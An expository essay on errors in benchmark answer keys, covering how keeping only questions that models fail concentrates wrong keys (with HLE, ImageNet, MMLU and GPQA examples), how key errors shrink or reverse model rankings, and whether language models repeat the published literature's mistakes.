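FutureHouse compared HLE's key with published papers, but papers can also be wrong. Suppose the key to a set of yes/no questions is wrong 20% of the time, the literature is wrong 10% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The key and the literature will then disagree on 26% of the questions. Only the key is wrong on 18% of all questions, and only the literature is wrong on 8%, so nearly a third of the keys that the audit flags are correct. Both are wrong on another 2%, and the audit misses these because the two agree.

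Many narrow questions have hardly any literature to check them against. One HLE question asks which of several foods researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating. Snakeflies are predatory insects, and the keyed answer is nectar. The author's solution refers to several papers that report this, but FutureHouse could not find one. It cited a study that found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar, in the stomachs of related insects.

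That is weak evidence against the key, because a single recorded sighting would make "nectar" correct. FutureHouse conceded that someone might have seen a snakefly do this once. Its better argument was that HLE's stated standard was objectively correct and unambiguous answers, and an expert who searched the literature would not arrive at this one. An auditor who counts the question as an error is applying that standard and has not shown that the answer is false.

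### Why keeping failures keeps errors

A grader marks a model wrong both when the question is too hard for it and when its answer is right but the key is wrong. HLE's model check could not distinguish these cases. A benchmark builder who keeps only the questions that models fail will discard many sound questions, because models can answer them, but few questions with wrong keys.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this as

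θ = πc / f

- π is the share of wrong keys before selection.
- c is the share of wrong-key questions that the builder keeps.
- f is the share of all questions that the builder keeps.
- θ is the share of wrong keys after selection, which is the key error rate e of the finished test.

The numerator, πc, is the share of questions in the original pool that have a wrong key and survive. Dividing it by f gives the share of surviving questions that have a wrong key.

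Suppose a benchmark builder starts with 10,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong key, and keeps only the questions that models fail. If the models fail 95% of the 500 questions with wrong keys and 10% of the 9,500 sound ones, the builder keeps 475 bad questions and 950 sound ones. The share of wrong keys is now 475 / 1,425, or 33%, which is more than six times the original share, even though the filtering added no new errors.

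Filtering with better models raises the share of wrong keys. If the models fail only 2% of the sound questions, the builder keeps 190 of those along with the same 475 bad ones, so 71% of the questions in the finished test have wrong keys.

HLE's published numbers show roughly how much its filter could have raised the error rate. About 13,000 questions emerged from 70,000 attempts, a pass rate of about 19%. Even if every question with a wrong key passed, the filter could multiply the error rate by at most 5.4. If 95% of them passed, an initial error rate of 3% would have been enough to produce the 15.4% that the organisers later estimated. This estimate is approximate, because several attempts could involve versions of one question and human reviewers removed some of the errors afterwards.

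The organisers encouraged authors to modify a question when models reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This may also create errors, because an author who keeps editing until the models fail may stop at an edit that made the question flawed.

### A test on 50,000 photographs

Measuring this effect requires knowing which answers were wrong before the filter ran. Guo used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because two teams had already relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand. In the newer relabelling, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and Guo counted the original label as wrong if the object it named was not among them. By this measure, 11.1% of the labels were wrong.

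Guo ran 103 image classifiers on these photographs and used different combinations of them to filter for hard images. A single standard classifier failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those had wrong labels, or 69% according to the older relabelling. Only 11% of the 1,892 were what a test builder would hope to find, correctly labelled pictures of one object that none of the models recognised.

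Guo's counts imply that all 66 classifiers disagreed with ImageNet's label on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images, against 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. So c was far below the 95% in the worked case. For most wrongly labelled images, at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as ImageNet, perhaps because it had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns in training. The share of errors was still much higher among the images that every classifier got "wrong", because a wrongly labelled image was roughly 13 times as likely to be one of them.

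Across these filters, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining photographs halved. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern and used it to predict the results for classifiers left out of the fit. On the same photographs, the predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Guo also imitated the filters behind three published image tests and tried the curve on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs.

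| Filter | Wrong labels among survivors, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on all 324 croppings of an image | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model, choosing among 200 classes, fails on ten croppings | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 photographs: all 66 models fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The curve's prediction was very inaccurate for ImageNet-A's selection rule. Limiting the model to 200 possible answers reduced the number of images the rule kept without making wrong labels more common among them. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction came within four points of the actual figure.

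On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the curve was wrong in the opposite direction, predicting too few errors under the strictest filters. Only 0.8% of the dataset's labels are wrong, but 7 of the 13 images that survived one filter were mislabelled. The best classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled picture, so few correctly labelled pictures survive the filter. Tests that models have nearly mastered are similar, and anyone who keeps only the hard questions from such a test should expect many of their keys to be wrong.

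Human checking after the filter can remove some of the wrong labels it collects. ImageNet-A's builders picked out clear pictures of single objects by hand. One annotator labelled 200 of the released images without seeing any model's answers. Among the 140 images the annotator could decide, 10% had wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet itself, but this estimate is loose because the annotator could not decide on the other 60. ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the ImageNet pictures that remain have no correct label.

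### From images to text

The formula holds for any test because it depends only on counts of questions. Guo's curve may not hold for text, and Guo's companion study of text answer keys is still in preparation. Unlike the ImageNet experiment, HLE also had human reviewers after the filter, although they did not have to check every solution.

The image study includes one test with answers in words, VQA v2, which asks questions about pictures. For 19% of its questions, fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer. Among the questions that all six of Guo's models failed, the share was 66%, close to what the curve predicted. These figures measure disagreement between people, which is not the same as error. The share was only 10.5% in AdVQA, another picture test whose builders also kept questions that fooled models. Guo suggests the share was lower because AdVQA's builders discarded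 questions that annotators judged invalid.

More direct evidence comes from medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on several sets of medical questions and found 107 that every model missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed the keys and judged 65 of the 107 (61%) to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Among 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, it faulted 60 keys (13%). The selection formula predicts this difference, but the reviewer was also a language model and may have the same misconceptions as the 12.

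When two models are marked wrong on the same question, they often choose the same option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, reports that this happened 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. Such agreement is a good reason to recheck a key, but it does not prove the key wrong.

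According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer that differed from the key. Human experts could resolve 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

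Known errors make up at least 2.1% of the 5,406 keys, and at least 91% of the 69 where all 12 models agreed on a different answer. This filter is narrower than HLE's, because the models had to agree with each other as well as fail, so the 91% can't be assumed to apply to HLE. The filter also caught only 34 of the 85 keys that an earlier expert review had corrected.

When answers are written out, selecting the questions that models fail can also collect questions they answered correctly but were marked wrong on. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looked at six questions, out of 198 in the graduate-level science test GPQA, on which four models agreed with each other and were marked wrong. In two cases the models were right and the grader rejected their answers because of formatting, for example "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". In a third, the models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole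 and the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. A benchmark builder who kept only the questions these models failed would have kept all three as hard chemistry and physics.

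## What key errors do to a score when they are unrelated to the model's errors

Key errors do the least harm when the model has no tendency to make the same mistakes. Such errors lower a good model's score by a predictable amount, and when answers are graded right or wrong, the better model usually still scores higher on average. It can score lower if the test grades probabilities, or if most of the key's errors go in one direction.

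### The agreement score

On a multiple-choice test with k options, a model's answer can match the key in two ways. Both can be right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the questions, where a is the model's true accuracy and e is the key error rate. Or both can be wrong in the same way. They are both wrong on a share (1 − a)e, and if wrong answers spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, they coincide on one in k − 1 of those. Adding the two gives the agreement score:

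A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e / (k − 1)

Suppose 18% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, about the share that HLE's organisers found doubtful in biology, chemistry and health. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the model and the key are both right on 73.8% of the questions (0.90 × 0.82) and share the same wrong answer on another 0.6% (0.10 × 0.18 / 3). The model's agreement score is therefore 74.4%, so its error rate appears to be 25.6% instead of 10%.

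If 18% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model would score 82%, because it would be marked wrong on those questions. In general, a perfect model scores 1 − e, where e is the fraction of keys that are wrong, and a model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys.

Someone who guesses at random scores 25% on this test however many keys are wrong. Wrong keys therefore pull scores toward the guessing rate, and the strongest models lose the most points. The gap between any two models shrinks too:

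gap in A = gap in a × (1 − e − e / (k − 1))

If 18% of the keys are wrong and each question has four options, the measured lead of one model over another is the true lead multiplied by 0.76, so a true lead of 5 points shows up as 3.8. For yes/no questions the factor is 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong keys, and it reaches zero when half the keys are wrong. For free-text questions it is close to 1 − e, because two wrong answers rarely match.

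All of this depends on the key's errors being unrelated to the model's. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, which derives similar formulas for medical tests, calls that assumption reasonable if the test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms. That condition is not well met when the model was trained on published papers and the key was also copied from published papers.

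### How many more questions a test needs

A smaller gap is harder to detect. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, analysed the yes/no case by giving each question a value of +1 if only the better model matches the key, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two models agree. Key errors turn some +1s into −1s and vice versa, but they don't change how often the models disagree. The average is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, while the random variation around it stays almost the same. Keeping the same chance of ranking the models correctly takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many questions, which is four times as many at e = 0.25.

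Suppose one model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and another 75%, and their errors are unrelated to each other. With a perfect key, the better model has a 95% chance of finishing ahead on a test of about 380 questions. If a quarter of the key's answers are wrong, the test needs about 1,510 questions to give it the same chance.

Dorner and Hardt show that a builder with a fixed budget often does better to pay for more questions than for a cleaner key. If annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently, taking the majority of three labels raises the key's accuracy to 89.6%. This makes the measured gap between two models 1.32 times as large, which helps about as much as having 1.74 times as many questions. The same money would have paid for three times as many questions with one label each. Dorner and Hardt proved that single labels are better once the budget is large enough,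 and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings gave the same result for smaller tests.

The result applies to ranking yes/no classifiers, and it assumes that questions are cheap and that annotators make mistakes independently. Neither assumption is safe for science tests. HLE's organisers paid up to $5,000 for a question, and if an abstract states a false conclusion, three annotators who read it will probably all copy it.

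### When the better model stays ahead

The agreement score A rises with true accuracy as long as e is below (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for yes/no questions and 75% for questions with four options. The more accurate model then has the higher expected score, although it can still score lower by chance on a short test.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related theorem that does not require wrong answers to be spread evenly. It assumes that the chance of each keyed answer depends only on the true answer, and that for every true answer, the key is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If a perfect classifier exists, it then gets the highest possible expected agreement score, 1 − e, and any classifier whose score approaches that maximum also approaches perfect accuracy. The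 theorem does not guarantee that the more accurate of two imperfect models will score higher.

Real keys are probably wrong more often on some questions than on others. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) allowed for this in yes/no problems in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. They showed that the best possible classifier stays the best if, on each question, a true "yes" and a true "no" are equally likely to be mislabeled, with a probability below one half. This result, too, applies only to the best classifier, not to the order of the others.

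Dorner and Hardt give the condition for two imperfect models. Only the questions on which the models disagree affect the measured lead. Suppose the better model alone is right on 15% of the questions and the worse model alone on 10%, a true lead of 5 points. If the key is wrong on 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, the measured lead is 0.4 × 15 − 0.9 × 10 = −3 points, so the worse model scores higher.

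This can't happen if the key is at least as accurate on the first group as on the second. Dorner and Hardt think this is likely, because the questions that a better model gets wrong tend to be hard for annotators too. But a key taken from old papers could be less accurate on the first group if only the better model's answers reflect later trials that overturned the papers' findings.

### Probabilities

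Many tests ask for a probability and grade it with the Brier score. Let p be the true probability that a claim holds, given everything the forecaster could know. If the key is wrong with probability e in either direction, the probability that the keyed answer is "yes" is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

If the true answer to a yes/no question is yes with probability p, and the key is wrong with probability e whatever the true answer, then the key's answer is yes with probability q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Forecasting q gives the best expected Brier score. Forecasting p instead makes the expected score worse by (p − q)² = e²(1 − 2p)². With p = 0.95 and e = 0.2, q is 0.77 and the difference is 0.032.

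Random key errors can reverse a ranking based on Brier scores. With a perfect key, a well-calibrated forecaster who states 95% has an expected score of 0.048, and one who states 77% for the same claims has 0.080 (lower is better). When a random 20% of the key's answers are wrong, the expected scores become 0.210 and 0.177. The same errors would not change the expected order under right-or-wrong grading. They also make the well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident, because the key has "yes" for only 77% of the claims given a 95% probability.

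Forecasters of physical quantities such as temperature have the same problem when instruments are inaccurate. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noise in the measured outcome generally favours more spread-out forecasts, and that scores can rank forecasts wrongly if the outcomes used to check them had different amounts of noise. So a model tested on small studies, whose results are noisier, can't be compared directly with one tested on large trials.

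### Keys with too many yeses

So far, we have assumed that errors in the key are equally likely in either direction. But papers mostly report positive results, so a key taken from them will often have "yes" for a false claim and seldom "no" for a true one.

Suppose half the claims in a test are true. The key has "yes" for all of these, but also for 40% of the false ones, so it is wrong on 20% of all claims. Two models take the test, and their errors are unrelated to the key's within each group of claims, true and false.

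| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on true claims | 100% | 70% |
| Correct on false claims | 60% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Agreement score | 76% | 65% |
| Average of agreement on keyed "yes" and keyed "no" | 71% | 75% |

Model 2 is more accurate but scores 11 points lower, because it rejects all the false claims, including those marked "yes" in the key. The theorem by Chen and colleagues still holds, since a perfect model would score 80% and beat both. They also give an upper limit on the error rate of a model that scores close to that ceiling. Model 1 is 4 points below the ceiling, so it can't be wrong on more than 20% of the questions, which is exactly its error rate. Model 2 is 15 points below it, so its limit is 75%, which is of little use to a test builder.

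The theorem also requires that a perfect classifier could exist, and one can't if the question leaves the answer uncertain. For instance, a model that sees only a study's methods might correctly put a 20% probability on the claim being true. Under this key, the keyed answer has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% chance of being "yes". Answering "yes" then gives the best expected agreement score, although the claim is probably false. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) makes the general point that counting errors is not a robust measure when true and false cases are mislabelled at different rates. Cannings and colleagues found that the allowable difference between those rates is smallest for cases whose probability of being true is near 50%.

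The last row of the table avoids the problem by averaging agreement on questions keyed "yes" and agreement on those keyed "no", which puts Model 2 ahead again. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof by Menon and colleagues that no other measure built from a model's error rates on these two groups keeps the same best classifier regardless of the key's error rates and the share of true claims. AUC, which measures only ranking, also keeps models in the right order under these assumptions, though key errors pull it toward 0.5. Neither measure helps if the key has "yes" for every question, because such a key contains no information about which claims are true.

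Key errors in one direction can distort some measures much more than the overall score. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated a perfect diagnostic model on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. The answer key came from a language model that found every sick patient but also labelled 10% of the healthy ones as sick. Only 1,000 of the 1,900 patients labelled sick had the disease, so the perfect model appears to detect only 53% of cases, even though it agrees with the key on 91% of patients. The paper's abstract attributes the 53% to a key that mislabels 5% of healthy patients, but that error rate would give 69%.

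In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) ran simulations with several widely used measures and found that the size and direction of the distortion depend on how common positive cases are and on the kind of errors in the reference data.

The Brier score also becomes lopsided, with almost all of the penalty falling on forecasters who are right to doubt a claim. Under the key in the table, a forecaster who correctly gives a claim a 20% probability loses 0.10 compared with one who states 52%. A forecaster who correctly gives a claim a 95% probability loses only 0.0004.

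A test builder who knows the error rates can correct for this. Let e0 be the share of false claims for which the key has "yes", and e1 the share of true claims for which it has "no". B_yes and B_no are the Brier scores that the forecast would get if the answer were "yes" or "no". Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, replace the usual score with

- keyed "yes": [(1 − e0) × B_yes − e1 × B_no] / (1 − e0 − e1)
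- keyed "no": [(1 − e1) × B_no − e0 × B_yes] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Averaged over the key's errors, this equals the Brier score against the truth. With e0 = 0.4 and e1 = 0, a 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the keyed answer is "yes" and −0.36 if it is "no", which averages 0.16, the same as with a perfect key. But the two possible scores are 1.0 apart instead of 0.6, and the gap widens as e0 + e1 approaches 1, so a precise average takes more questions. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) used this rule for forecasts of replications in SCORE, with error rates estimated from the forecasters' own answers.

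### Numerical answers

When the keyed answer is a measured effect, it nearly always differs somewhat from the truth, because the study sampled a limited number of people. Let t be the true effect, y the published estimate, m the model's prediction and s² the sampling variance, which is the square of the estimate's standard error. Then

(m − y)² = (m − t)² + (y − t)² − 2(m − t)(y − t)

The second term averages s². The third averages zero if the estimate is unbiased and its error is unrelated to the prediction. That leaves

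expected squared error = true squared error + sampling variance

A comparison of two groups of 50 people has a sampling variance of about 0.04 on the scale of Cohen's d, so even a perfect model would have a measured squared error of about 0.04. If one model's predictions are off by 0.1 and another's by 0.2, their true squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, but their measured squared errors will be about 0.05 and 0.08. The models are still ranked correctly, but the second model's squared error looks only 1.6 times as large as the first's instead of four times.

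Noise also lowers correlations between predictions and results, because it adds variation to the results that no one could have predicted. If V is the variance of the true effects across the questions, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + s²))

If V is also 0.04, half of the variation in the published effects is noise. Perfect predictions would correlate with the published effects at 0.71, and predictions that correlate with the true effects at 0.80 would correlate with the published ones at 0.57. The noise lowers every model's expected correlation on the same test by the same factor, so it doesn't change their expected order. The same model would get a lower correlation on a test built from smaller studies or from studies whose true effects are more alike.

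Papers usually report standard errors, so a test builder can subtract the average sampling variance from the measured squared error, as researchers have done with predictions of economic trials. This removes chance error on average, but not bias. If the true effect is 0.20 and selective publication raises the average published estimate to 0.30, a model that predicts 0.20 still has a squared error of 0.01 after the subtraction, while one that predicts 0.30 appears perfect.

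A standard error also leaves out coding mistakes, hidden differences between the groups and differences between populations. The reversals in SCORE suggest that such differences are common. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) treats errors that multiply the true value separately from errors that add to it. Subtracting one fixed variance suits only the additive errors.

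The subtraction can also produce an impossible result if the model has seen the paper. A model that outputs the published number has a measured squared error of zero, which becomes −0.04 after the correction.

### Simulations with random errors

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much random errors in the key disturb rankings of language models. They asked 44 models yes/no questions about whether a tool would help, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule computes each answer in the key from the tool's properties, and the researchers altered those properties until a quarter of the key's answers had changed. The models kept their order both in how well they told helpful uses from unhelpful ones and in how readily they answered "yes", although the estimates of that readiness shifted.

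In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulations in which they randomly flipped a language model's labels for responses in safety tests. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975, where 1 means an identical order. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a similar correlation, 0.956 at worst, for random errors in the questions' category tags rather than in their answers.

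These results match what the formulas predict for models that differ a lot in ability. The order of models with similar ability is less reliable. On a yes/no test of 1,000 questions, a model with 81% true accuracy scores higher than one with 80% about 71% of the time if the key is perfect and the two models' errors are unrelated. If a quarter of the key's answers are wrong, this falls to 61%. A ranking of dozens of models could therefore stay nearly the same overall while the top two changed places.

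Random flips also leave out the errors that do the most harm, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't rule out systematic bias. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that real mistakes follow patterns. Some come from the rule used to build a test, which can mark a response correct because it meets a formal requirement, even when another response is better. Others pass from one test to another. For example, errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappear in later tests, sometimes in many generated variants of the same question. A simulation that flips each answer separately treats the errors in those variants as independent, although they all come from one original mistake.

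*BenchMarker* (2026) examined real flaws in question wording, using 10 models and 12 multiple-choice tests. Removing the questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number at random. The researchers expect larger changes among models of similar ability.

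## When the model shares the key's mistakes

Random errors in a key pull scores toward the guessing rate but usually leave the better model ahead. However, a worse model can outscore a better one if it tends to give the same wrong answers as the key, as a model that has learned from the 2011 paper may do on the statin question.

### How the less accurate model can win

Let g be a model's accuracy on the questions whose key is correct. Let s be the chance that, on a question whose key is wrong, the model gives the key's wrong answer. The agreement score is then

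A = g(1 − e) + s × e

On a yes/no test with independent errors, s is 1 − g, because the model is wrong equally often whether the key is right or wrong. Shared errors make s larger. Suppose two models take a yes/no test in which 20% of the keys are wrong.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g, accuracy where the key is correct | 80% | 75% |
| s, chance of repeating a wrong key | 10% | 60% |
| Agreement score | 66% | 72% |
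| True accuracy | 82% | 68% |

Model 2 is 14 points less accurate but scores 6 points higher. On the 80% of questions with a correct key, it is 5 points less accurate, which lowers its overall score by 4 points. On the 20% where the key is wrong, it matches the key 50 points more often, which raises its overall score by 10.

The order flips when 0.50 × e is greater than 0.05 × (1 − e), which happens once e exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In general, the threshold for e is the gap in g divided by the sum of the gaps in g and s. If the two models were only 1 point apart in g, the order would flip with 2% of the keys wrong.

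Adding questions makes this worse. If the two models' errors are otherwise unrelated, Model 2 scores higher about four times in five on a test of 100 questions and almost every time on a test of 1,000.

Numerical answers have the same problem. Suppose papers on some topic report an average correlation of 0.25 and the true value is 0.10, matching the median original and replication effects in SCORE. Apart from sampling noise, a forecaster who says 0.25 has a squared error of zero against the papers, while one who says 0.10 has a squared error of 0.0225. Even a forecaster who says 0.35 scores better than the one who is right, with a squared error of 0.01. Ranking forecasters by how well their answers correlate with the papers' results would avoid this if papers inflated every effect by the same factor, but false findings and true ones are not inflated equally.

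### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one, called the reference test, on the same patients. The reference test makes mistakes, and the new test can repeat them for a physical reason. For example, a PCR test for COVID-19 will almost certainly detect the virus if any is on the swab, so when it misses an infection, the swab probably picked up no virus. A rapid antigen test on a swab from the same part of the nose will probably miss that infection too.

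*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) formally defines this pattern as a "tendency to wrongly agree" with the reference. A new test has this tendency if, when the reference is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the error as to get the patient right. For a yes/no answer key, this means the model is at least 50% likely to repeat an error in the key (s ≥ 50%).

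Obradović applied the idea to BinaxNOW, a widely used antigen test. In the study behind its emergency authorisation in the United States, the test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. Drawing on other research, Obradović assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. Of every 100 infected people, PCR would then find 90, and the antigen test would find about 76 of those. Few people with a negative PCR result had a positive antigen test, so the antigen test could have found at most about 4 of the other 10. Under these assumptions, its true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

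A language model and an answer key that both draw on published papers can repeat the same errors from those papers, just as two tests that use the same swab can both be wrong if the swab was taken badly.

### What the score alone can establish

A test builder who knows A and e, but not s, can still put limits on true accuracy. At worst, the model gave the key's wrong answer on every question with a wrong key, so its true accuracy is A − e. At best, it answered all of those questions correctly and got no credit for them, so its true accuracy is A + e. With 20% of the keys wrong, Model 2, which scored 72%, could be anywhere from 52% to 92% accurate, and Model 1 anywhere from 46% to 86%.

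These ranges overlap too much to show which model is better. Each wrong key can take a point from the better model and give one to the worse model, so without further assumptions a lead is conclusive only if it is larger than 2e, which is 40 points here. The ranges widen if the error rate is uncertain. If e could be anything from 10% to 25%, Model 2's range becomes 47% to 97%.

Assumptions about s narrow the range, but a wrong assumption can make the results less accurate. If the builder assumes that the errors are independent, the formula for yes/no tests gives a single figure for each model, 77% for Model 1 and 87% for Model 2, which widens Model 2's false lead from 6 points to 10. If the builder instead assumes that a model tends to wrongly agree with the key, its true accuracy can't be higher than its agreement score. Model 2's range then shrinks to between 52% and 72%, which contains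 its true accuracy of 68%. For Model 1, which rarely repeats the key's mistakes, the same assumption would rule out the true figure of 82%.

Shared errors are hard to detect without knowing the true answers. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) gives a partial method for three yes/no classifiers, which here could be two models and the key. The method counts how often each of the eight possible combinations of answers occurs. If the errors are independent, these counts determine how accurate each classifier is and what share of the true answers are "yes", except that a second solution with the two labels swapped fits equally well. If the errors are related, the formula almost always gives a share that no whole number of questions could produce.

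Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited practical use because real classifiers' errors are nearly always slightly correlated. It can also miss correlated errors when all three classifiers are equally accurate and equally correlated. This is worrying for models of similar ability trained on similar text.

### Do language models repeat the literature's errors?

There is good reason to expect language models to share the key's mistakes, because they learn from published papers and most failed experiments never become papers. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the results.

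Lee argues that models trained on such a literature will overestimate how often experiments succeed, but does not test this. Lee instead proposes an experiment in which models would receive the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each one's chance of success. The closest evidence Lee offers is a chemistry study in which adding failed reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions.

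*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) also makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment. It defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan estimates the gap at 92% minus 36%, or 56 points. The 36% is a replication rate, so this estimate counts every failed replication as a false finding and is probably too large. Chauhan then estimates that AI systems for research could amplify the distortion 2.18 times as they search for papers, summarise them and judge the results. That number is the product of three multipliers that Chauhan chose after reading related studies and describes as first-order estimates.

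Direct measurements exist mainly for retracted papers. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, took 61 claims from well-known retracted papers and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or in line with research, and 1.1% described it as false. For example, the model affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model was more careful about health claims, and consistently cast doubt on three related to COVID-19.

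The two-thirds figure is not an estimate of s, because a retracted claim can still be true and Thelwall and colleagues did not include a comparison group of similar false claims that no journal had published. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the papers and how much from a general tendency to answer yes.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without internet access on 161 prominent papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models said that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted. All three were wrong about the same 125 papers, compared with about 98 if their answers had been unrelated. One likely reason is that some retractions are much better known than others. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that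 a published claim is sound.

Internet access does not solve the problem by itself. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of the 15 correctly on all five tasks, which included summarising the paper and explaining why it was retracted. Three tools made for research did not do this for any of the papers. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. Newer models may do better.

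Models can also weaken the qualifications in a sound paper. Chauhan cites a study in which model-written summaries overgeneralised the findings in 26% to 73% of cases, and did so nearly five times as often as human summaries. The same thing happened with the statin question, where "seems to reduce" became "yes".

In 2022, before any of these studies, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. Chauhan cites it as evidence that models can reproduce false beliefs common in their training text. TruthfulQA tested earlier models on popular misconceptions, so it supports this mechanism but provides little evidence about how current models treat scientific findings.

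Some evidence suggests that models do not simply repeat the key's mistakes. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used four models to simulate the participants in 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology. Nine of the experiments had replicated with human participants and five had not. If the models had simply learned the original findings, their simulated participants should also have shown the five effects that failed to replicate.

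The results differed a lot between models. At one common randomness setting, the published scores imply that Mistral 7B reproduced 5 of the 7 usable effects that had replicated and only 1 of the 4 that had not. GPT-4o, at the same setting, reproduced 2 of the 6 that had replicated and 3 of the 4 that had not. These counts are very small and change with the setting. Saynova and colleagues also counted a simulation as a failed replication if nearly all the answers were identical, so a model can appear to reject false findings just by showing few effects of any kind.

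Simulated experiments also tend to give larger effects than human ones, according to both *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Answers that vary too little also inflate standardised effects, so this may have nothing to do with papers that overstate their effects.

### Scoring the same predictions twice

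A more direct check is to compare one set of predictions with both the original findings and the replications. A model that has learned the literature's errors should match the originals more often than the replications. Very few studies have done this. One is *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to simulate participants in experiments that were also from Many Labs 2.

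Of the eight experiments that could be analysed, the simulations matched the original result in three and the replication result in three. Two experiments count in both groups because the original and the replication agreed. In a study of how people choose between two parents in a custody case, GPT-3.5 showed the original effect, which the replication had not found. In a study of whether reading about orderly events makes people more eager to pursue their goals, it showed no effect, like the replication.

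One case in each direction isn't enough to settle the question. Park and colleagues also had to drop six other experiments because GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time. There seems to be no larger comparison of this kind with newer models, so nobody has a good estimate of s for published findings.

### Wrong keys as training rewards

Developers also use answer keys to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each question several times, a program compares the answers with the key, and training makes the matching answers more likely. If the key is wrong, the model can learn the error.

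*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) sorts wrong keys by whether any of the model's own attempts produce the key's wrong answer. If none do, every attempt gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question because the usual training method compares attempts with each other. If some do, training reinforces the wrong answer. Training is therefore most likely to entrench errors that the model already shares with the key.

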